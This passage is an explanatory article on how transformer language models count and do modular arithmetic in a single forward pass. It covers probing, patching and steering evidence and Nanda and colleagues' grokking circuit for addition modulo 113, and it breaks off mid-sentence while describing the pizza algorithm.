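# How Transformers Count and Do Modular Arithmetic Without Chain of Thought

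## What does it mean to count or add without writing out steps?

A language model counts or adds without chain of thought when it answers without first writing out any steps. For example, when asked "What is six months after August?", it produces "February" as its first word. Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns text into lists of numbers, changes those lists through a fixed series of layers, and then predicts the next piece of text. A model that writes out no steps must do the working in those numbers. Counting and small sums are convenient for studying this hidden working because the right answer is clear and a researcher can change the input by one unit at a time.

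### One question through a transformer

The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the running example the tokens that matter most are "six", "August" and the last token of the prompt, here the question mark. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value at the token's position. The model also needs to register where in the text the token stands. In the textbook design, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out formally, it adds a second vector that depends only on the position *i*:

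$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

Here WE is the word embedding of token *w* and PE is the positional encoding. Many current models add position information during the attention step instead, but this does not affect what follows.

From here on, every position keeps one vector, and each layer reads from that vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the vector has enough dimensions to hold several pieces of information at once. The hidden state at "August" could record, in different directions, that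 the token is a month, which month it is, and that the number six came shortly before.

A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At position *i* a head computes a query vector, and at every position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and key sets a weight, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at *i*:

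$$y_i = W^{(O)} \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{key}}}}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which prevents a position from receiving information from later tokens. Because "six" comes before "August" in the question, the hidden state at "six" cannot depend on "August" at any layer. The model can combine the two inputs only at "August" or a later position. Likewise, the hidden state at the third item of a list depends only on the tokens up to and including that item, and if the list comes before the question, the items' hidden states cannot depend on the question.

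The second part of the layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each position's vector separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the residual stream. The MLP can't use other positions' vectors, so it can combine "August" with "six" only after an attention head has brought information about both to the same position.

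After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at the final prompt token, the answer position, and multiplies it by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If "February" has the highest probability, the model's most likely answer is right. The hidden states at other positions affect this result only through the information that attention heads move from them to the answer position. A forward pass is one run from the embeddings through every layer to the scores.

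### One pass or many

A model's designers fix its number of layers before training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers whether the list in the prompt holds five items or five hundred. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more sequential stages. In each layer, an attention head can read from other positions only what earlier layers have written there. The longest possible chain of dependent steps therefore grows with the number of layers, not with the length of the text.

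A person counting six months forward from August goes through September, October, November, December and January to reach February, and each step depends on the one before. A model that did this in a single pass, using one layer per month, would need six layers for the question above, and an offset of a hundred months would take more layers than GPT-3 has. Not every calculation needs such a chain. A hundred ticks on a page can be added in any order, or all at once, and an attention head that averages over a hundred positions does something close to that in one step. Fixed depth limits procedures in which each step depends on the previous one, so part of the puzzle is whether a model has found a procedure with fewer sequential steps than the one a person would use.

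Written steps lift the limit. A model with chain of thought might produce "August is month 8. 8 + 6 = 14. 14 − 12 = 2. Month 2 is February." After each token the model appends what it has just produced to its input and runs again. With *F* for one forward pass that maps a text to a next token, and a dot for joining texts, Kolaitis and Sengupta write the text after *i* such runs as

$$F^{0}(w) = w, \qquad F^{i}(w) = F^{i-1}(w) \cdot F\big(F^{i-1}(w)\big)$$

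The model may have needed most of its layers to work out the number 14 in one pass. In the next pass, 14 is an input token, available from the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for the next step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) compares each intermediate token to a recurrent state, a memory that a network carries from one step to the next. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) estimates that a task with *D* dependent steps needs about *D*/*L* extra tokens in a model of *L* layers. That estimate is for "contemplation tokens", vectors that stand in for written words and can carry far more information than a written word. Theorists have also proved, under standard conjectures, that no transformer can solve certain problems if it answers immediately.

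Many recent models can work either way. Qwen3 and Gemma-4, two model families with downloadable weights, can switch between thinking and non-thinking modes using the same weights. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch for a counting task in which the non-thinking mode gives a direct answer, a bare total such as "Total: 8". Filler tokens and looped models are borderline cases that don't count as direct answers here. Filler tokens, the subject of *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), are tokens such as a row of dots before the answer. They contain no reasoning a reader could follow, but they give the model extra positions to compute in. Looped models, which *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes among other designs, run the same layers several times before they output a token, which adds depth without writing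 anything.

### Clock arithmetic and counting

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic with numbers that start again after a fixed value, the modulus. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because a clock face starts again after twelve. The expression *a* mod *m* is the remainder when *a* is divided by *m*, and modular addition of *a* and *b* means (*a* + *b*) mod *m*. If the months are numbered from January as 1, August is 8, and six months later is 8 + 6 = 14. Dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, so the month is February. A remainder of 0 means December.

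A cyclic offset task is a question about what comes a given number of steps away in a repeating sequence. Weekdays have modulus 7, and hours on a 24-hour clock have modulus 24. If Monday is 1, three days after Friday is 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so the answer is Monday. Unlike a bare sum, these tasks usually start from a word, so the model has to convert "August" into something that can serve as 8. Many of the questions also don't test modular arithmetic, because they never pass the end of the cycle. For example, two months after March is 3 + 2 = 5, or May, which ordinary addition gets right.

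The second family of tasks is counting: the items in a list, the times a letter occurs in a word, the records scattered through a long document, the characters on a line so far. Let *x* be 1 at each item that qualifies and 0 at every other. The count then follows the recurrence

$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_i = c_{i-1} + x_i$$

and the answer is the last *c*. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, define a closely related task this way (which of two letters has occurred more often, with +1 for one letter and −1 for the other). They add a caution that applies to every task here: the recurrence defines the right answer and does not assume that the model keeps a running count. The answer is equally the sum of all the *x* values taken together, in no particular order. The two formulas always agree on the total, but a network built around one would have different hidden states from a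 network built around the other.

### Rival accounts of calendar offsets

A model could get from "six months after August" to "February" by at least four procedures, so a correct answer does not show which one it used. Each procedure should produce different information in the model's hidden states along the way. Researchers check for these differences by reading quantities out of the hidden states and by altering the states to see whether the answer changes.

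The model might have memorised a table. Twelve months and offsets from one to twelve make only 144 questions, few enough to store. Some neurons would become active when "August" and "six" are both present, and would write "February" into the hidden state at the answer position. That hidden state would go from the two inputs to the answer without representing a number in between. The table would have no entry for an offset that never came up in training, such as 43 months.

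A model might instead combine partial heuristics, rules that each narrow down the possible answers. Suppose it has to find the month six months after August. One rule could be that an even-numbered month plus an even offset gives an even-numbered month. Another could be that six months after a late month is early in the next year. Each rule would raise the scores of several months, and February would score highest because more rules favour it than any other month. The model's hidden states would hold a collection of these partial results. Removing a rule should make particular mistakes more likely. Without the rule about even numbers, for example, January and March should become more likely answers.

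A model could add months geometrically, by rotating around a circle. If the months sit on a clock face 30 degrees apart, with August at 240 degrees, adding six months is a turn of 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of February. The model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same direction. A hidden state can hold an angle as two numbers, its sine and its cosine. For a number *n* and a period *T*, these are sin(2π*n*/*T*) and cos(2π*n*/*T*), and the pair of directions that holds them is called a Fourier feature. If the model adds this way, a circle of period 12 should be present at the layer where month and offset combine, and a circle of period 7 for weekdays.

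The model might instead add in the ordinary way and then reduce the sum modulo 12. To find the month six months after August, it would treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to "February" in later layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this account with rotation, using the August question as its example. If the model uses ordinary addition, its middle layers should represent 14 in the same form as they would for "6 + 8 =", and it could sometimes get the sum right but the month wrong.

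A model could also represent an ordinary sum as angles on circles of period 10 and 100, much as the wheels of a car's mileage counter hold its digits, so finding a circle does not establish rotation without checking its period. The heuristic account is hard to separate from the rotation account for the same reason, since a rule about even and odd numbers amounts to a Fourier feature of period 2. A cleaner test is to compare questions with the same answer but different ordinary sums. Six months after August and seven months after July both sum to 14, while one month after January sums to 2, and all three give February.

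| Account | August + 6 compared with July + 7 | August + 6 compared with January + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Nothing in common until "February" appears | Nothing in common until "February" appears |
| Partial heuristics | Most fragments in common | Some in common; any fragment about a new year differs |
| Rotation | Same angle, 60 degrees | Same angle, 60 degrees |
| Addition, then reduction | Same number, 14 | 14 against 2, until the reduction |

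### Rival accounts of counting

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) frame the main question as whether a model counts by summing information from all items at once or by reading out a count already stored in the context.

In the stored version, the model keeps a running count. In "apple, apple, apple", the hidden state at the third "apple" would hold a 3, and the answer position would need to attend only to the last item. A researcher should be able to read a number from the hidden state at each item, and that number should rise by one each time. Replacing the last item's hidden state with one from a longer list should change the answer to the longer list's count. It is unclear how the running count would arise. Passing it from each item to the next takes one layer per item, and a long list would need more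 layers than the model has, so the model might instead compute each item's number directly from all the items before it. If the count does pass from item to item, changing an early item's number should change every later number.

Alternatively, the model might compute the total only at the answer position. Each item's hidden state would record only whether that item qualifies, and attention heads at the answer position would gather these records from the whole list. Erasing the record for any one qualifying item should then lower the answer by about one, wherever the item is in the list.

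A third possibility is that the model estimates the number of items from the length of the text, or from a stand-in for length such as the number of commas, rather than counting them. Its hidden states would then track how much text has gone by, and replacing "apple" with "a ripe green apple" throughout should raise the estimate, although the number of items is the same. This possibility is hard to rule out using a list of one-word items where every word and every comma is one token. The *k*-th item in such a list always stands at position 2*k* − 1, so a number recovered from its hidden state could be either the count or the position. Only lists with items of uneven length can separate the two.

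More than one of these accounts may hold for the same model. For example, the model could keep a running count in the hidden states at the items but answer with a rough guess that doesn't use it. Xue and colleagues make a related distinction between two explanations for wrong direct answers. Either the model never forms the count, or it forms the count and fails to use it. Recovering the right number from the hidden states at the items is evidence against the first explanation, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that number.

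## How can a number be read from hidden states, and what does the reading prove?

To find out whether a model holds a count at some position, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a quantity from hidden states while the language model's weights stay fixed. For list counting, a researcher runs a few hundred lists through the language model, saves the hidden state at the answer position after one layer, and trains the probe to predict the true number of items from each saved state. If the probe predicts the count correctly for new lists, the count is decodable from that layer. Researchers can also intervene by changing a hidden state during a forward pass and observing what happens to the answer. Probing takes less compute than intervening, but its results are easier to misread.

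### Linear probes for counts

A linear probe predicts the count as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred lists many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly and fail on anything new. Ridge regression discourages this with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i (w \cdot h_i + b - c_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

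Here *h*ᵢ is the hidden state for list *i*, *c*ᵢ is its true count, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to seven chat models. They used 520 lists of common English words, 40 for each length from 3 to 15, and tested each probe on lists it had not been trained on.

One measure of success is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average count:

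$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

Another measure is rounded accuracy, the share of predictions that round to the right whole number. A probe can have a high R² and still get every count wrong. Suppose a probe is off by 0.6 on every list. If all lengths from 3 to 15 are equally common, their variance is 14, so R² is 1 − 0.36/14, or about 0.97, but no prediction rounds to the right number. For Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, the last-layer probe was off by 0.20 on average, and 92% of its predictions rounded correctly.

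Some researchers train a classifier instead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies how many times a letter occurs in a word, using a probe that computes a separate weighted sum for each possible count and picks the count with the highest sum. Unlike regression, a classifier can succeed even if the counts don't lie roughly in order along one direction, so its success tells us less about how the model stores the number.

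### Probes for angles, and the logit lens

A straight line is the wrong shape to look for if the model stores a number as an angle. To find a Fourier feature of period *T*, Feucht and colleagues trained a pair of linear probes on the hidden state *h* at the last token of prompts such as "8+5=". One probe matches the sine of the sum and the other matches the cosine. Training minimises the average of each squared error over the prompts:

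$$\left(w_{\sin}\cdot h + b_{\sin} - \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\right)^2, \qquad \left(w_{\cos}\cdot h + b_{\cos} - \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}\right)^2$$

For 8 + 5 and a period of 10, the sum 13 lies at 468 degrees, which is the same direction as 108 degrees. The probe's targets are therefore 0.95 for the sine and −0.31 for the cosine. Its two outputs together give an angle, which identifies the last digit of the sum but cannot distinguish 13 from 3. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for every whole-number period up to 150, so that they could compare the fit for a period the model really uses with the fit for nearby periods. Very long periods need more care, because a short stretch of a large circle is almost straight. A probe with a period of 150 could fit the numbers from 1 to 10 quite well even if the model stored them along a line.

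Circular probes do the same for months or weekdays, with the targets spaced evenly around a circle. The danger is that so few points are easy to fit. In a space of thousands of dimensions, some pair of linear probes will place almost any seven hidden states exactly on a circle in weekday order. Feucht and colleagues reduced this freedom by searching only within the five directions along which the hidden states varied most. This restricts the fit much more for twelve months than for seven weekdays.

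The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own final normalisation and output matrix *W*ᵤ to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which gives every token *t* a score:

$$L(t) = \big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h)\big)_t$$

The result shows which answer the model would rank highest if it skipped the remaining layers. The lens has no fitted weights, so it can't memorise a data set. But it misses a lot of information. For example, a middle layer may store the number 14 in directions that the output matrix does not map to the token "14", and later layers may convert it. A trained probe could find the number there when the lens does not.

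### A perfect score with no counting

Suppose that every prompt starts with the same six tokens and then repeats the word "apple" *n* times. The last "apple" is at position 6 + *n*. Suppose also that the model keeps the position in one direction *u* of its hidden state, so that *u* · *h* = 6 + *n*, and that it never counts anything. A probe with weights *u* and a constant of −6 gives

$$u \cdot h - 6 = (6 + n) - 6 = n$$

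The probe's R² is 1 and its rounded accuracy is 100%. It decodes the position where the list ends, and in these prompts that position determines the number of items.

The same problem can affect real data. In Ait Hou and colleagues' example lists of common words, five words take five tokens and eleven words take eleven. On such lists alone, a probe could score well by reading position instead of count. They also built lists of random strings, in which eleven items took 49 tokens, so a probe that reads position should give very different results from one that reads count.

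Several standard controls would not catch the probe in the invented example:

| Control | What the researcher does | What happens to the position reader |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Pairs each hidden state with the count of another list and retrains the probe | Falls to chance, exactly as a real count probe would |
| Unseen words | Trains on "apple" and tests on "pear" | Still perfect |
| Counts outside the training range | Trains on short lists and tests on longer ones | Still perfect, if position continues along the same line |
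| Equal length, different counts | Fixes the number of words and varies how many qualify | Gives the same number for every list |

To run the last control, a researcher could ask the model for the number of fruits in "apple chair apple apple lamp" and in "apple chair stool desk lamp". Both lists have five words, but the counts are 3 and 1. A probe that can distinguish these counts is using something other than position.

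Another control is to shuffle the labels, which shows how well a probe with thousands of weights can do when the labels have no relation to the hidden states. Ait Hou and colleagues got about 7% accuracy with shuffled labels, close to the 1 in 13 expected from guessing, so their high scores on the real labels do not come from fitting noise.

They also trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on longer ones. Its predictions averaged about 9.9 for every length from 11 to 15, and none rounded to the correct count. But when they left out only one length between 11 and 14 and trained on all the others, more than 70% of predictions for the missing length were correct. The hidden states seem to hold the count in a form that lets a linear probe fill in a value between known ones but not extend past them. The failure past 10 is also evidence against the simplest kind of position reader,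 whose predictions would have kept rising, though a model could store position along a curve instead.

Matching the length is sometimes not enough either. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, asked 16 models how often a given letter occurs in a word. In their original sample, words with high counts tended to be long, so a predictor given only the word's length was right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common count. Probes on the hidden states beat the best predictor that used only the word in just 2 of the 16 models.

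After the counts were balanced at each length, two more shortcuts appeared. About half of the questions with an answer of three asked about the letter "e", so the letter in the question predicted the count with 46% accuracy. The number of repeated letters in the word predicted it with 59% accuracy. With these shortcuts also removed, the best word-only predictor reached 40%, and probes beat it in 14 of the 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples. A probe's score on letter counts therefore means little unless we know how well the word alone predicts the count.

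### The case for and against control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred. In a letter-counting version, "banana" might be given a random count of 1 every time it appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising which label goes with each word. Shuffled labels don't test this, because the same word can get a different label each time, which leaves no consistent pairing to memorise.

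A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for part-of-speech tagging with hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was barely more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising random labels. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, and to distrust a flexible probe when the test set repeats words from the training set.

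High selectivity does not show that a model has counted, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property being tested. The position reader in the "apple" example would predict the true counts perfectly but fail on random labels for words, because position does not identify a word. Its selectivity would be very high even though the model did no counting.

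*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control tasks themselves. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. This makes the control task easier in an important way, since the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection has little force for letter counts, because a word's letter count is also fixed.

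Another objection is that control accuracy may depend partly on the hidden states, whereas the usual reading assumes that it depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang found that the same kind of linear probe reached 71.2% on random labels with ELMo's first layer but 65.2% with its second, and they suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the same work suggested the opposite.

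Datta and colleagues argue that their letter-counting study does not need control tasks because each word appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorised counts don't help at test time. Hewitt and Liang's analysis supports them. The best possible score on a control task is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance on the rest. When the sets share no words, the best possible score is chance, so running the control task would add nothing.

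Testing a probe on words that weren't in its training set prevents it from succeeding by memorising whole words, but it can still go wrong in other ways. Acharya and colleagues therefore don't rely on this separation alone. When they used it, word length still predicted the counts of unseen words. They also note that different words can share a token. If "-ness" is a token, a probe for the letter "s" could learn that words ending in it usually have at least two, and then do well on "kindness" even if that word wasn't in its training set. For counting studies, separate word sets and a strong word-only baseline are more useful than a control task.

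A researcher can build a probe without trained weights by subtracting the average hidden state for one class from the average for another and using the difference as a direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with two controls, shuffled labels and random directions. The controls differed more in their spread than in their averages, so comparing only with the average random result could be misleading.

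### Changing the hidden state

Even a well-controlled probe leaves open whether the model uses the number. One way to test this is to edit the hidden state so that the probe reads a different count. The smallest edit that moves the reading from *ĉ* to a target *c*′ is

$$h' = h + (c' - \hat{c})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Ait Hou and colleagues replaced the probe's reading with the true count in lists that a model had miscounted, and they report that they found no effect. Later layers may not use the direction that works best for reading a number.

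In ablation, a researcher sets the output of an attention head, an MLP or a few neurons to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much accuracy falls. A large fall shows that later layers used something from that component, but not that they used a number. Zero may also be a very unusual value for the component, so the fall could come from giving later layers an unfamiliar input. Using the average reduces this risk. A small fall is also ambiguous, because other components may supply the same information.

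Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. Datta and colleagues pair a "clean" prompt, which asks for the number of a's in "apple", with a "corrupted" one that asks about "ada". They score each run by Δ, the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of the two likeliest wrong answers. They then put one hidden state from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far Δ moves back towards its clean value. With Δ₁ for the clean run, Δ₀ for the corrupted run and Δ′ for the corrupted run after the patch, the restored share is

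$$s = \frac{\Delta' - \Delta_0}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_0}$$

If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference between the two runs. A fraction of zero means the patch had no effect, and a negative fraction means it moved the model further from the clean answer.

Patching shows that a hidden state carries information that affects the answer, but it copies the whole state, so count can again be confused with length. If a researcher copies the last item's state from a ten-word list into a five-word list and the answer rises from 5 to 10, the model may have used a count or a position. Two lists of equal length with different counts make a better pair. The same caution applies to CountScope, a patching tool that Hasani and colleagues built to read counts.

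Steering changes a hidden state along chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Feucht and colleagues used their sine and cosine probes for this. Let *ŝ* and *ĉ* now be the two probe outputs, *r* = √(*ŝ*² + *ĉ*²) the radius of the circle, and θ′ = 2π*n*′/*T* the angle for a new number *n*′. The steered state is

$$h' = h + (\alpha r \sin\theta' - \hat{s})\,\hat{w}_{\sin} + (\alpha r \cos\theta' - \hat{c})\,\hat{w}_{\cos}$$

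where *ŵ* is a probe's direction scaled to length one and α sets the strength. They repeat the edit for each relevant period. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so if the model uses that sum, steering it to 6 should change the answer from July to June. They needed α = 10, which makes the circle ten times its normal size, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully override later layers. An edit that large could also have side effects. Useful controls are to push equally hard in a random direction, as Ait Hou and colleagues did in their steering experiments, and to check how many correct answers the same push ruins.

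Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns which part of the hidden state to swap. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the variables in the computation, such as a starting month and an offset. DAS then trains a matrix *R* with *k* columns, each a direction of length one at right angles to the others, while the language model stays fixed. Given a hidden state *h*ₒ from the original prompt and *h*꜀ from another prompt, it makes the swap

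$$h' = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o)$$

The formula replaces the part of *h*ₒ along those *k* directions with the matching part of *h*꜀. For example, the original prompt might ask for the month two months after April, and the other prompt for the month six months after October. If *R* has isolated the starting month, the swap should change the answer to December, two months after October. Training adjusts *R* to raise the probability of the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

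Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it depends on how later layers use the information. But DAS searches for directions whose swaps produce the predicted answers, so it can overfit just as a probe can. Researchers therefore need to measure this accuracy on new pairs of prompts. They also need pairs for which rival hypotheses predict different answers, since otherwise a high score wouldn't be evidence for one over another.

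### A scale of evidence

These methods support claims of different strength about a number in a model:

| Level | What researchers have to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe recovers the number from new inputs and beats predictors based on length, position or word identity | Whether the model uses the number |
| Changes the answer as predicted | Replacing or editing the number in the hidden state produces the particular answer that the hypothesis predicts | How the model computes the number |
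| The parameters that compute it are known | Specific weights or neurons take the inputs, produce the number and account for most of the model's accuracy | Whether other models and prompts use the same method |

The logit lens gives evidence at the decodable level, since it changes nothing in the model. Ablation falls between the first two levels. It shows that a component matters, but a drop in accuracy is much less specific than a change in the answer from July to June. Patching and steering must do more than make a wrong answer more likely. They reach the middle level only if the researcher can say in advance which answer should appear.

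Few studies of large models reach the top level of evidence. Feucht and colleagues come close for ordinary addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one MLP, and setting these to zero cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When they removed all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%. They also found which periods each group of neurons responds to and writes. They did not trace how the model turns a number into the name of a month, so the evidence for that step reaches only the middle level.

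## How does a small transformer trained on modular addition compute it?

Researchers understand arithmetic without chain of thought best in networks small enough to examine weight by weight. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it did so. Each prompt has three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and the model answers at the equals sign. The model has 4 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The number tokens start as arbitrary labels, so the model has to learn even that 8 comes after 7.

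### Addition as rotation

The trained embeddings place every number on several circles. On a circle of frequency *k*, going from one number to the next is a turn of *k*/*P* of a full circle, where *P* is the modulus. With *w* = 2π*k*/*P*, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, and its hidden state holds cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). This is a Fourier feature of period *P*/*k*. The attention heads and the MLP then produce the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, which follow from two trigonometric identities:

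$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The cosine and sine of *wc* are fixed numbers stored in the output weights, so this step is only a weighted sum. A candidate gets the highest score, 1, when its angle matches the angle of the sum of the inputs.

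In the August example, the sum is 8 + 6 with modulus 12 and frequency 1, which puts 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°. The cosine and sine of 240° are −0.5 and −0.866, and those of 180° are −1 and 0. The identities give

$$\cos 420^\circ = (-0.5)(-1) - (-0.866)(0) = 0.5$$

$$\sin 420^\circ = (-0.866)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.866$$

These are also the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2. Candidate 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

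The hard part for a neural network is the multiplication, because no weighted sum of cos(*wa*) and cos(*wb*) equals their product. Attention can multiply, since a head scales each value vector by an attention weight and both can depend on the inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the weight that a head puts on *a* is close to

$$0.5 + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb)$$

with constants α and β. When the value vector also holds sines and cosines of that frequency, the head's output contains products such as cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*). Two of the four heads work this way, each at its own frequency. The other two seem only to make the embeddings larger. The model uses five frequencies, so for the remaining three the MLP has to form the products.

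### Why the model needs several circles

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring positions on a circle are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. Changing the frequency doesn't widen this gap, because 113 is prime and every frequency uses the same 113 positions in a different order.

That change of order makes a combination of circles useful. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same numbers are almost opposite each other, and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores −0.990. The model's five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their waves add up at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With equal weights, the right answer would total 5, an answer wrong by 8 about 1.4, and one wrong by 16 about 2.6.

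### The evidence in the weights

Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of this account. A Fourier transform of the embeddings showed only six frequencies with non-negligible amplitude, and the later parts of the model use five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the scores are almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five key frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the scores.

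The ablations are stronger evidence. They measure the model's loss, which is low when the model gives the right answers high probability. The trained model's loss was 0.00000024. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss, and keeping only the key frequencies in the final scores cut it by 70%. The rest of the network's activity therefore seems to be noise, probably left over from training.

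They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of one frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by 3%. Four more models trained from different random starting weights used the same method with three or four key frequencies each, although the frequencies differed between models. Few claims about a network's algorithm have this much support, but the evidence is more specific about the MLP's output than about how the computation is split between attention and the MLP.

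### What the measures showed during training

These models answer their training questions perfectly early on, but only much later become accurate on questions they haven't seen. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 in two-layer transformers, so some researchers suspected that the transformer architecture caused it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts how experiments on simpler networks soon ruled that out.

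Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two measures. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its scores. Excluded loss is its loss on the training questions when only those frequencies are removed, so this loss rises as the model comes to depend on them. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
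| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell; the key frequencies played no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but test loss stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly |

The rotation method was therefore mostly in place before test accuracy rose. Until cleanup, the model's memorised answers were still interfering with the scores. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, then removed them. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the models did not grok. Both measures use the frequencies of the finished model, so they explain grokking after the fact but can't predict when it will happen.

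*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related theory by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever produces the same result with smaller weights. The theory correctly predicted two new effects: "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised loses the ability after further training on too little data, and "semi-grokking", where late generalisation is only partial.

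He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also found three stages, using a network without attention and a modulus of 23. They agree with Nanda and colleagues that weight decay removes what is left of memorisation. But in their network the weights were still growing when test loss fell sharply, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network the weights had been shrinking since circuit formation began. The order of events may depend on the architecture and the strength of the weight decay.

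### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation method the clock and reported a second method that avoids multiplying the inputs. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In one version, they fixed attention to always weight the inputs equally, so it could only add them.

The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint of the two inputs. For 8 and 6 on the clock face, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. That is half of 420°. In general the midpoint is

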